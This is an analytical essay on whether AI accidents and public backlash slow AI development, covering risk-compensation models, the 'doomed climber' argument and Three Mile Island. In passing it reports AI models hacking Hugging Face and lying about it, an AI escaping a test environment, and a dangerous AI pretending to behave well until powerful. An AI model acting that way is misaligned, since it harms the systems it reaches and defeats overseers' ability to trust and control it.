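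Companies helped to spread this belief. In January 2025, the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, the chief executive of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the belief benefits the companies that promote it. Rivalry with China is real, but officials' fear of stopping AI development partly reflects years of lobbying, and it could ease if they came to see an accident as a greater danger than China. They might also learn to live with accidents. RAND (2026) suggests that damaging incidents may persist, and that AI's value will depend on how much benefit remains after accounting for the harm from these incidents.

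An accident could even speed up AI development. If a Chinese system killed many people in Taiwan, American politicians would probably treat it as an attack and spend more on American AI. An American system that killed people in an allied country would be more likely to embarrass the United States into slowing down. In the theoretical model of an AI race described earlier, accidents can similarly speed up development even without a foreign country to blame. No AI accident is known to have had this effect, though the Hugging Face hack prompted Lohn to call for the United States to build more competitive open models.

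### How many deaths would force a halt?

In online discussions, guesses at how many deaths an AI accident would have to cause to slow development range from about 100,000 to hundreds of millions. There is little historical evidence for any such threshold. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people, and the United States responded by invading two countries. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans and led to no comparable effort to prevent another pandemic.

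Risk analysts have tried to express the social cost of an accident that kills *N* people as a function of *N*^α. If α is 1, an accident that kills a hundred people counts the same as a hundred accidents that kill one person each, and if α is 1.5, it counts ten times as much. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), argued that no formula based on deaths alone is adequate, partly because people treat an accident as a sign of future trouble. An accident that kills nobody can therefore have large effects if it suggests worse to come.

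Gain-of-function research is a good example. In 2014, a safety lapse at a US government laboratory potentially exposed about 75 workers to anthrax, and scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox in another government building. Nobody died, but the government paused funding for some gain-of-function experiments for three years. The table compares this with the two larger events.

| Event | Deaths | Culprit | Timing | Policy that already had supporters | Response |
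|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory lapses, 2014 | None | Government laboratories | Two discoveries within weeks | Limits on gain-of-function research | Three-year pause in some US funding |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Almost 3,000 | Al-Qaeda | One morning | Removing Iraq's government | Invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Millions | Disputed | Several years | Limits on gain-of-function research | No global ban |

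A visible culprit and a sudden, dramatic event seem to affect the reaction more than the number of deaths does. One participant in the online discussions expected more outrage if humanoid robots killed 3,000 Americans on camera than if a virus killed a million and investigators discovered six months later that AI had made it. Someone replying to Soares added that politicians may act faster when they feel personally at risk.

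Policies prepared before a disaster seem to influence what the response targets. Iraq's government had little to do with the September 11 attacks, but some American officials already wanted to remove it. The lapses with anthrax and smallpox didn't involve gain-of-function experiments, but critics had been trying to restrict those experiments for years. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough people in government had prepared beforehand. The same disaster could also help people who had prepared a plan to build AI faster.

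COVID shows that having a policy ready isn't enough by itself, although the pandemic's effects may not be over. In 2025, President Trump changed American policy on gain-of-function research by executive order. Wain-Hobson, in *Caring, the problem within*, says that progress had taken 13 years and that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia had not followed. Three events chosen with hindsight can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a fixed number of deaths is a poor predictor.

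### When incidents add up

People may also react little to each incident and still become more worried over time. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, told Kahn and Forlini in July 2026 that the Hugging Face hack might not lead to regulation on its own, but that it followed several other "wake-up moments for U.S. regulators". His main example was Mythos, an Anthropic model whose ability to find weaknesses in software had alarmed security officials that spring. The Trump administration had come into office wanting little regulation of AI, but by July it had briefly restricted two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to hold back one of its own.

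This is good evidence that officials can change their minds without a catastrophe. It is weaker evidence that carelessness slows AI, because Mythos's capabilities alarmed officials, and a more careful developer could have built an equally capable model. The government's measures also restricted the release of models but left companies free to train new ones.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's account and normalization of deviance could both be right about different people, though they seem to contradict each other. Staff who see small failures every week may get used to them, while officials who hear only about the worst failures may notice that these are getting worse. Roush (1994) argued in *Catastrophe and Control* that accidents such as Three Mile Island and the Bhopal gas leak also taught ordinary citizens how complex technologies work and who controls them.

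If the effects of incidents do add up, judging the delay from each one separately is misleading. If every fifth serious incident led to a stop that delayed the frontier by 30 weeks, four out of five incidents would appear to cause no delay, but the average delay would be six weeks per incident. A developer that prevented one of the first four would still have postponed the stop.

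## The case that public opposition grows whatever the safety record

People can turn against AI even if no model ever escapes or hacks anything. They may worry about losing their jobs or paying more for electricity, distrust the billionaires who run AI companies, or feel that a machine shouldn't make art or act as somebody's girlfriend. Safety work does little about these concerns. Testing a model for dangerous abilities doesn't lower electricity bills, and a more reliable model can probably replace more workers.

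On this view, a backlash could slow AI a great deal, but it would slow careful developers about as much as careless ones. Suppose three weeks of safety work lowers the chance of a backlash from 40% to 39%, and a backlash would delay frontier AI by two years. The work then prevents about one week of delay on average, which is less than the three weeks it takes.

### Opposition without an accident

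The timing gives this view some support. In May 2026, two months before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) attributed the growing hostility to fears about jobs, electricity rates, inequality and the environment, but did not list accidents. However, Anthropic's Mythos model had already alarmed security officials that spring. Five days after the first article, Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* (2026) also cited misuse, misinformation and privacy, which safety work can help address.

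Psychologists have found better evidence in how people talk about AI. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, found that American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 used about as much moral language about AI as about vaccines and genetically modified food. The sharpest rise followed a commercial success rather than an accident. It came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to the researchers' summary in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026).

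The researchers also surveyed representative samples of Americans. Between 6% and 44% opposed AI outright, depending on what it was for, and most of these opponents said they would not change their minds even if AI proved safe and beneficial. Yet they usually gave practical reasons for their opposition, so a company could fix every problem a critic mentions and still not win the critic over. The researchers later gave some participants a task that AI could help with. People whose earlier moral objections were one standard deviation stronger used AI 42% less, in some cases more than a year and a half after the survey.

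These results are less relevant to the pace of progress than they look. People can decline to use a chatbot without campaigning against it, and the surveys covered uses of AI rather than the training of new models. Outright opponents were also a minority for every use, so an accident might still change the views of the majority in either direction.

Objections to automation look more practical. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations, trying to separate doubts about AI's performance from objections in principle. Participants accepted automation for about 30% of the occupations with today's AI, and for 58% if they imagined AI that was better and cheaper than a person, according to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*. Much of the resistance might therefore fade as AI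 improves. But approving of automation is easier in a survey than after a layoff, and participants didn't accept it for the other 42% of occupations even when they imagined superior AI.

### How stigma might slow research

An essay written in May 2023 for a forecasting contest made the boldest version of this argument. The contest asked how likely it was that, by 2043, someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The essay criticized forecasters for studying how hard the technical problems are while assuming that researchers, money and chips will keep arriving. It argued that all three could run short if the public came to see AI as evil, and that this could slow AI more than even a strict legal ban.

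The author expected unemployment, sex and violence to set off the backlash. Lawyers, accountants and other professionals who lost their jobs would have the education and free time to organise. Deepfake pornography and sex robots would disgust both religious conservatives and feminists. Terrorists and stalkers would use AI systems as weapons. Only the violence and some of the deepfakes would count as safety failures, because a chatbot that takes over a lawyer's work or convincingly simulates a girlfriend is working as its makers intended.

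Stigma would then spread from the technology to everyone connected with it. The author imagined that parents would disown AI researchers and nobody would date them, and expected many researchers to leave for video games or cybersecurity. Investors who already avoid tobacco and weapons would avoid AI too. A large company that owned a small AI lab would close or sell it as the stigma drove down the company's share price. Cloud providers, banks and even caterers might refuse AI companies as customers. Politicians would find it easier to pass laws against AI once voters thought it was wrong, as they did with chemical weapons after the First World War and human cloning in the 1990s. Ordinary people would help enforce these laws by reporting anyone who broke them.

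Some of these comparisons weaken the argument. Weapons, tobacco and gambling companies still find staff and investors, despite decades of disapproval. Researchers who study the genetics of behaviour have also carried on through years of hostility. The essay argues that AI researchers would be easier to shame because they are used to admiration. That may be true, but people can also learn to put up with disapproval if the work pays well.

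### What has happened since 2023

The author was right that the public would turn against AI, but the unemployment that was supposed to cause this has mostly not arrived. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that economists at Goldman Sachs have yet to see a wave of layoffs caused by AI, although fear of one is feeding the opposition. The backlash is also less global than the author predicted. Worldwide, the share of people who expect AI to do more good than harm rose slightly between 2024 and 2025.

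The prediction about money looks wrong so far. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, beating the record SpaceX set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Many investors are evidently willing to own shares in an unpopular industry if they expect large returns.

Researchers have not left in large numbers either. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after scientists. One Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, but several colleagues who endorsed the criticism stayed. Researchers have mostly used their bargaining power to change their employers' policies. OpenAI's staff say they helped move the company from resisting regulation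 towards working with state lawmakers, and its president dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. This influence has limits, since OpenAI also fired three employees in October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

These researchers also seem more worried about the models than about what their neighbours think of them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies, and some insiders want to stop training new models altogether. This is better evidence for the view that safety work protects progress. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI companies' chief executives must prioritise safety if they want to keep the best researchers. If stigma started to drive people out, the most scrupulous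 might leave first, which would make the companies less careful but not necessarily much slower.

Political support also protects the industry. President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "HOAX" that would only help China, as Wright (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*. The companies have continued to train stronger models. Researchers disliked by half the country can still feel patriotic if the president thinks their work is vital.

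The essay was more accurate about suppliers and politicians, but for a different reason. The companies' main difficulty has been with towns that don't want data centres, and Morgan Stanley's analysts were already calling public opposition an emerging "binding constraint" in May, according to Axios. Some candidates who had supported data centres then struggled in the November elections. Residents can object to higher electricity bills without thinking AI is evil. Local costs may therefore slow AI more than moral disgust does, and safety work can do even less about them.

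The author also expected a peaceful movement. Most opponents have been peaceful, but in April 2026 someone threw an incendiary device at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The man charged with attempted murder pleaded not guilty. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that San Francisco police have responded to several threats against OpenAI and Anthropic employees. Violence might scare off some recruits, or it might discredit the campaigners and win the companies sympathy.

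### From distrust to a pause

Trevor Klee made a similar complaint about forecasts in an essay for an earlier contest. In March 1979, an executive at Westinghouse, which built nuclear reactors, protested that a new film about a cover-up at a power plant was a "character assassination of an entire industry". The accident at Three Mile Island happened ten days later. Klee thinks people who forecast AI progress make the same mistake as the executive, because they consider chips and algorithms but forget that the public can stop that progress. The contest's organisers gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043, and Klee argued for 2%.

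Klee imagines how narrow scandals could lead to broad rules. In one scenario, a school's AI security system refuses to lift a lockdown during a shooting, trapping pupils inside, and angry parents win a law requiring human control over every AI system. In another, a drug cartel uses AI to design new forms of methamphetamine, and the US Drug Enforcement Administration starts to restrict AI research. Klee admits that none of these scenarios would end AI development, though each would make it slower and more expensive. They all begin with an accident or a crime, so the essay gives developers a reason to invest in safety, even though Klee blames forecasters for ignoring the public.

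Klee also answers the objection that China would keep developing AI anyway. The Chinese government has often sacrificed economic growth to keep control, as when it cracked down on its own technology companies. If Western officials said AI could become a rival to governments, Chinese officials might be quicker than anyone to restrict it. This is possible, but a government that wants control may also want powerful AI for itself, and could restrict public use while its laboratories continue their work.

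A later forum post describes three ways AI development might slow down. In the first, worries about jobs, children's safety, deepfakes and privacy build until a broad coalition forces politicians to act. This could happen without a disaster, and the post compares it to the public opposition that held back genetically modified crops in Europe. In the second, politicians come to believe that AI could wipe out humanity, perhaps after a warning shot that they blame on AI itself. In the third, security officials decide that superintelligence would threaten their country no matter who built it, and seek an agreement with their rivals to hold back. The post describes this third route as fragile, because officials who thought they could hide or defend their data centres might prefer to race.

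Getting governments to take AI more seriously could therefore backfire. Officials who understand how powerful AI might become, but not how dangerous, have a reason to speed up its development. The author thinks the risk is greatest when governments are fairly alert to AI but don't yet understand that they could lose control of it.

The coalition route depends least on accidents, but it may not slow frontier research. People angry about jobs object to companies using AI, and most have no particular reason to care about models that developers train but don't release. OpenAI and Anthropic already have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and Mills reports a debate about reserving future models for internal use. A backlash that blocked releases could widen this gap while capability kept rising, at least until lost revenue reduced the companies' spending on training.

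### Whether the causes can be separated

People who favour safety work reply that accidents, and the way companies handle them, help to shape fear of AI and distrust of its makers. Calls for a pause grew in Congress and Silicon Valley after the Hugging Face hack, Wright reports, and similar hacks by Anthropic's and Meta's models made many people wonder whether the companies controlled their own technology. The economist Paul Krugman (2026), in *One More Reason Americans Hate AI*, describes a movement that began with people who didn't want a data centre nearby and broadened into doubts about the whole technology. His explanation includes models that hack systems and lie about it, the small number of jobs that data centres create, and the wealth going to a few oligarchs. Krugman doesn't say how much each of these matters, and people who are angry about all of them probably couldn't separate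 them either.

An accident can also give people with other grievances a reason to act. Suppose anger about jobs and bills creates a 10% chance of a halt to training without an accident, and a serious accident raises that to 60%. Safety work that cuts the chance of an accident from 30% to 20% then lowers the overall chance of a halt from 25% to 20%. If the public instead has no other grievances, and a halt follows 10% of accidents and never happens otherwise, the same work lowers the chance of a halt from 3% to 2%. If the work takes three weeks, it saves time on average only if a halt would delay the frontier by more than 60 weeks in the first case, or more than 300 weeks in the second.

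The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how widespread anger about issues other than safety can make safety work more valuable, but only if accidents and those grievances reinforce each other. If people are already angry enough to force a halt, preventing an accident won't prevent the halt. If they are angry only about data centres, they may block those whether or not an accident happens.

Another weakness of the reply is that people who work on safety cause some of the fear. Krugman lists the industry's own warnings of extinction and mass unemployment among the reasons Americans dislike AI. Wright traces a wave of panic in September to a post by Evan Hubinger about the chance that AI could wipe out humanity within a decade. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on keeping AI systems in line with human interests. Disclosing near misses can frighten people too. Careful companies may therefore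 have fewer accidents and still provoke more opposition.

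## Whether preventing small accidents makes a large one more likely

If safety work keeps AI development moving by preventing accidents that would interrupt it, people who think AI is moving too fast may see that work as part of the problem, because a company that avoids small accidents can carry on until it has a very large one. Believing that accidents would slow AI is different from believing that anyone should slow it, and a person who believes both can still try to prevent accidents.

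### The doomed climber

*AI safety: A climb to Armageddon?*, a philosophy paper by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), describes a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher, but she will still fall eventually. A fall from four feet might break a few bones, while a fall from much higher could kill her, so anyone who is sure she will fall should refuse her the chalk.

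The philosophers think that AI safety measures can work like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. AI will, on average, be more powerful at its first failure with safety measures than without them.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

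If all four premises are true, people shouldn't provide the safety measures. Only the first premise requires certainty. The second and third are about averages, so one powerful system that fails harmlessly wouldn't refute them. "Failure" here means an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, though Cappelen and colleagues say some other definitions would also work. No known AI accident has come close to that, so the hacks of 2026 wouldn't count as failures.

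The argument is meant to cover only safety measures that encourage people to build something more dangerous. Making AI safer may well lead developers to build more powerful AI, but sterilising scalpels has no similar effect.

### Three replies

Cappelen and colleagues call the first reply Optimism. An optimist denies that failure is certain, but it isn't enough to expect fewer disasters, because a longer wait for the next disaster gives AI more time to become powerful. Safety has to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to this:

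- **Bottlenecking.** Every safety system relies on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or an off switch, which limits how reliable the whole system can be.
- **The Perfection Barrier.** Each step towards perfect safety is harder than the last, just as hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. Causing damage takes no such precision.
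- **Equilibrium Fluctuation.** Even if AI helps to improve safety as fast as it adds danger, the danger will sometimes get ahead for a while, and a lapse does more harm the later it comes.

The second reply, Mitigation, accepts that AI will fail and tries to limit the damage, like putting a net under the climber. It faces the same obstacles, and undoing damage is often harder than preventing it. But Cappelen and colleagues concede that handles fixed to the cliff would make climbing easier and also give the climber something to grab as she fell. She might then suffer less harm on average, even though she fell from higher up.

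The third reply, holism, is that we should also consider what happens after the first failure. Some holists think that AI's benefits will outweigh even a final catastrophe, a view Cappelen and colleagues consider a dangerous gamble. Others expect people to learn more from a serious failure than from a mild one. Cappelen and colleagues answer that fallible organisations would have to apply those lessons, and probably couldn't do so quickly or reliably enough.

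In one holist example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack much deadlier, but is obviously still right. Cappelen and colleagues agree that the village should be saved, but doubt that AI is similar. They argue that later AI disasters are not certain, and that an early one might frighten people into preventing them. They add that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding, which could bring a final disaster sooner.

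### Does failure have to be certain?

One online commenter on the paper asked whether it was simply assuming its conclusion. Certainty does a lot of the work, but a weaker version of the argument can do without it. Let *p*₀ and *p*₁ again be the chances of a failure without and with safety work, and let *L*₀ and *L*₁ be the harm that the failure would do in each case. Safety work makes things worse on average if

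*p*₁ × *L*₁ > *p*₀ × *L*₀.

Suppose a failure is certain without safety work and would kill 10,000 people. With safety work, any failure would come later and kill a million. The work would reduce expected deaths only if it cut the chance of failure below 1%. If the later failure would kill only 30,000, cutting the chance below a third would be enough. The argument can therefore hold even if the later failure is uncertain, as long as safety work increases the damage by a larger factor than it reduces the chance of failure.

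The argument also depends on later accidents doing more damage than earlier ones. Cappelen and colleagues accept that once the climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, climbing further may not make the fall any worse. If AI could already kill everyone, delaying the disaster would just give people more years to live.

A more serious weakness is that the argument barely addresses what happens after the first fall. The climber lands on the ground, but AI developers who have an accident keep their chips, models and staff, and can start again from close to where they were. If they do, refusing safety measures means suffering the small disaster and then the large one as well. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. But this reply works only if an accident sets developers back a long way or teaches them to stop earlier next time.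 Anyone who thinks AI development will continue despite accidents therefore has little reason to accept the argument.

Developers may also push ahead without measures that prevent small accidents. Another commenter observed that people are rushing to advance AI even though they don't know of any promising way to align it, meaning to make it pursue the goals people intend. A third pointed out that the main safety measure some campaigners want is a pause, which wouldn't help anyone build more advanced AI.

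Some safety work, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, seems to prevent small accidents while making a large one more likely. Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* that a lot of alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. An obedient AI could still help someone build a terrible weapon, so alignment alone wouldn't remove the danger.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) reports that researchers can improve some aspects of safety, such as a model's ability to detect unusual inputs, without making the model much more capable in general. It recommends that safety researchers test whether their methods also improve general capabilities. But *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) warns that well-meant safety measures often make accidents more likely, because they add complexity or make a whole system depend on one central part.

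### When greater safety leads to greater risk

A developer might respond to better safety by building something more dangerous. Economists call this behaviour risk compensation. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024) applies the idea to AI with a simple model.

In the model, *S* is the amount of safety work and *C* is how capable the AI is, or how widely the developer deploys it. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is

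*P* = e^(−*C*/*S*),

so it falls as capability rises and increases with safety work. The developer values a catastrophe at zero and survival at *C* + *k*. The constant *k* is the value of life without AI, again compared with a catastrophe. It is positive if the developer would rather have no AI than a catastrophe, as most people presumably would.

Other people do the safety work first. The developer then chooses *C* to maximise its expected value, which is

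e^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*).

Adding capability makes survival more valuable but less likely. The derivative with respect to *C* is

e^(−*C*/*S*) × [1 − (*C* + *k*)/*S*],

which is zero when *C* = *S* − *k*. If *S* is no greater than *k*, the developer builds nothing and there is no risk. Above that point, it responds to each extra unit of safety work by adding a unit of capability. The chance of survival becomes e^(−1 + *k*/*S*), which falls as *S* rises if *k* is positive.

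The table shows the effect of doubling safety work from *S* = 2 to *S* = 4. The last two rows add a limit on *C*, since more capability or wider use may at some point stop benefiting the developer.

| Developer's situation | Choice of *C* | Survival before | Survival after, if *C* stayed the same | Survival after the developer responds | Benefit offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0, no limit | 2, then 4 | 37% | 61% | 37% | All |
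| *k* = 1, no limit | 1, then 3 | 61% | 78% | 47% | More than all |
| *k* = 1, *C* at most 1.5 | 1, then 1.5 | 61% | 78% | 69% | About half |
| *k* = 1, *C* at most 1 | 1, then 1 | 61% | 78% | 78% | None |

In the second row, the developer triples its capability when safety work only doubles. It had been cautious because it had something to lose, and the extra safety work led it to take a much bigger risk.

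Aircraft show how the effect can change over time. Trammell points out that if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, so there would be fewer crashes. Making planes safe enough for passengers therefore at first increased the number of accidents. Later improvements greatly reduced the risk of each flight, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly.

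AI developers fit the more worrying rows only if they are giving up a lot for safety. A commenter on Trammell's essay doubted this and described the world as roughly "full steam ahead". Trammell agreed that there wasn't much restraint, but expected more as AI became more dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic have since shown some of that restraint. In the autumn of 2026, they delayed training and held back models partly because their safeguards weren't ready. Better safeguards would probably have let them move sooner, so safety research may now be speeding up AI at those companies.

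This doesn't show that the research makes a catastrophe more likely. The formula for survival is an assumption, and other formulas can give milder results. Trammell notes that researchers who measure the effects of safety improvements usually find at least some benefit. Developers also take time to respond, and the risk is lower in the meantime. Because *C* covers both capability and deployment, a developer might respond by giving more people access to an existing model, which wouldn't directly speed up frontier research.

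Overconfidence may be a bigger problem. If the developer with *k* = 1 and *S* = 2 thinks its safety work is twice as effective as it is, it chooses *C* = 3 instead of 1, and the chance of survival drops from 61% to 22%. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* mentions a similar concern, that safety work could create a false sense of safety and lead companies to deploy models earlier. Tests that reveal how dangerous a model is should have the opposite effect. Governments could also combine safety requirements with a limit on capability, which would leave developers less room to offset the added safety by making models more capable.

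### Do small accidents teach anyone?

The case for letting small accidents happen is stronger if people learn from them. Accidents sometimes prompt precautions, as the laboratory lapses of 2014 did, but NASA got used to the shuttle's damaged seals.

People may not know that an accident involved AI. In October 2026 the programmer Willison (2026) looked into stray edits to a Wikipedia sandbox, a page where people can practise editing. The edits had apparently begun in May, and his best guess was that AI agents had made most of them during training. Nobody can draw a lesson about AI training from an incident like this until someone works out what caused it.

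Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, argue that preventing minor accidents gives people insight into how to prevent catastrophic ones. To stop a model from escaping a test environment, for example, an engineer has to find out how it might get out, and that knowledge could help contain a stronger model.

Whether safety work hides small failures depends on how it prevents them. A monitoring system can block an attempted hack and keep a record of it. If the developer reports such near misses to its rivals and the government, they can learn much of what an accident would have taught them. Retraining a model until it rarely misbehaves may instead hide the problem, because the remaining failures are harder to find and their cause may still be there.

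But it can't reproduce the outrage. If politicians will act only after people have died, successful prevention does remove a reason for them to act.

### Relying on accidents

In *AI Survival Stories*, a paper on how humanity might survive the development of extremely powerful AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne worry that preventing small accidents could make a large one more likely. In one of their scenarios, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody restricts AI. Ten years later, a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They suggest putting more effort into "accident leveraging", or using any accident that occurs to win support for a ban on dangerous research.

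Sterri and Skjelbred also want a ban, but they doubt that it is ethical to bring one about by making serious accidents more likely. The ban might never come, or might prove unnecessary. An accident would have to be bad enough to alarm people but not so bad that it was too late to respond. Companies could dismiss a small one as a fixable fault. A useful accident may never happen, because a dangerous AI could behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending.

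Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they want people to be ready to act when an accident happens, and don't support causing accidents or allowing them in any morally important sense. Someone allows an accident in this sense, they say, if they know they could have prevented it and others would ordinarily expect them to help. This defence works well for a campaigner who prepares legislation instead of testing models, but less well for a developer's safety staff, whose job is to prevent accidents. The original paper also suggests that supporters of accident leveraging may have reason to prefer holding companies liable after an accident over requiring licences beforehand, because licences would prevent more accidents. Preferring liability for that reason comes uncomfortably close to choosing to have accidents.

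Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use anger about job losses to win a ban. They suggest that campaigners might support faster automation in the short run, so that workers are harmed early enough to organise. They admit that this is ethically dubious, but think it is better than relying on accidents, because society generally lets companies replace workers with machines and automation benefits almost everyone in the long run. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne aren't convinced that it would work. They don't know of a good example of worker unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation, and the more widely companies use AI, the harder it is to get rid of, so this plan could also end up speeding up AI.

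### Is an accident a good way to set the pace?

Whether slowing AI is good depends partly on what happens during the delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers racing from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three developers face the same cap on the share of their computing power they can use to make models more capable, the race takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4%.

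These numbers describe an invented scenario, but they help show why a delay might be useful. In Gan's model, safety research produces knowledge that protects people from later, stronger systems. A year of it cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. Catastrophe is therefore far from certain, unlike the climber's fall. If nobody learned anything during the delay, moving slowly could increase the risk, because people would spend more time living with dangerous systems. More safety research without a limit on speed helps less. If all three developers raced but spent 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would still be about 54%.

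A halt that follows an accident may be very different from Gan's common limit. It could apply to only one company, and Gan finds that restraint by a single developer achieves much less than a rule for everyone. It could stop safety research along with all other work. Its length would probably depend on how frightened people were, which may have little to do with how long researchers need to make the next model safe.

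An accident can also lead to limits on the wrong activity, as the 2014 lapses did with gain-of-function research. Halting the wrong activity could delay useful medicines and other benefits, much as ending a nuclear building programme means less low-carbon electricity. In every case, the delay begins only after the accident has harmed someone or nearly done so.

People who want slower AI can campaign for a common limit without waiting for a disaster, while also supporting safety work. Doing so may even help them if a disaster comes because, as Sterri and Skjelbred point out, it is hard to campaign convincingly for safety by citing an accident one did nothing to prevent.

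## Did Three Mile Island stop nuclear power in the United States?

Orders for new reactors in the United States had collapsed by 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Electric utilities stopped ordering reactors around the time of the accident, but dozens that they had already ordered opened in the years after it. Many people still believe that the accident ended the growth of American nuclear power, and both CNAS and the forum essay that predicts a near shutdown of AI research use it to warn about AI.

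### What happened in March 1979

Early on 28 March 1979, a pump failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and one of its two reactors shut down automatically. A stuck valve then let cooling water escape, so the fuel overheated and part of the core melted (Claims Journal, 2019). The operators had confusing and partly contradictory instrument readings, and nobody had trained them for that combination of faults. Barkett and colleagues treat the accident as another case of normalized deviance, because staff had spent years handling small faults with improvised fixes that they didn't systematically report. A presidential commission blamed the way both the industry and its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, approached safety.

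The physical harm seems to have been very small. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the 2 million people in the area received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem of radiation, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's own association, says in *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* that nobody died or was injured. The effect on public opinion was much larger. Before the accident, about 60% of Americans supported building more nuclear plants and 30% opposed it. Immediately afterwards, about 45% were on each side.

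### Orders and cancellations

A utility orders a reactor, then needs a permit to build it and later a licence to run it. The table gives the yearly counts from the US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits | Operable reactors at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 8 | 27 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 | 42 |
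| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 63 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 67 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 71 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 75 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 78 |
| 1983 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 81 |

Reactor orders fell by 90% between 1973 and 1975. Cancellations were also common before the accident, with 46 in the five years before 1979 and 54 in the five years that followed. *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) puts 40% of US cancellations before the accident.

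Orders fell from 41 to none between those two five-year periods, but looking only at that comparison could lead someone to blame the accident for the whole drop. CNAS's figure of a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide is a statistical association, so it may also include part of a decline that had already begun.

The permits are better evidence that the accident mattered. The government issued 13 in 1978, two in 1979 and none in the years that followed. Permits would have ended eventually because utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors, but the accident probably made this happen sooner.

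The number of operable reactors kept rising for another decade, reaching 112 in 1990, as utilities finished plants they had ordered long before. This counts against the claim by Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, that the accident halted the growth of the American fleet. They also argue that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths. They start from a goal of 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, but American utilities ordered only 259 reactors between 1953 and 2003, so that goal is a poor guide to what would have happened without the accident.

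### Why utilities had stopped ordering reactors

Hultman and Koomey set out the economic causes in an earlier and longer version of their article, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (2011). From about 1960 to the early 1970s, American electricity use grew by about 7% a year, fast enough to double every ten years, and utilities planned for this to continue. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth slowed to about 3%, at which rate doubling takes more than 23 years. Utilities normally aim for 15 to 20% more generating capacity than they need at the busiest time of year. By 1975 they had 35% more, and the surplus stayed at 30% or above until at least 1984. An industry representative said at the time that utilities "suddenly found that they were overcommitted".

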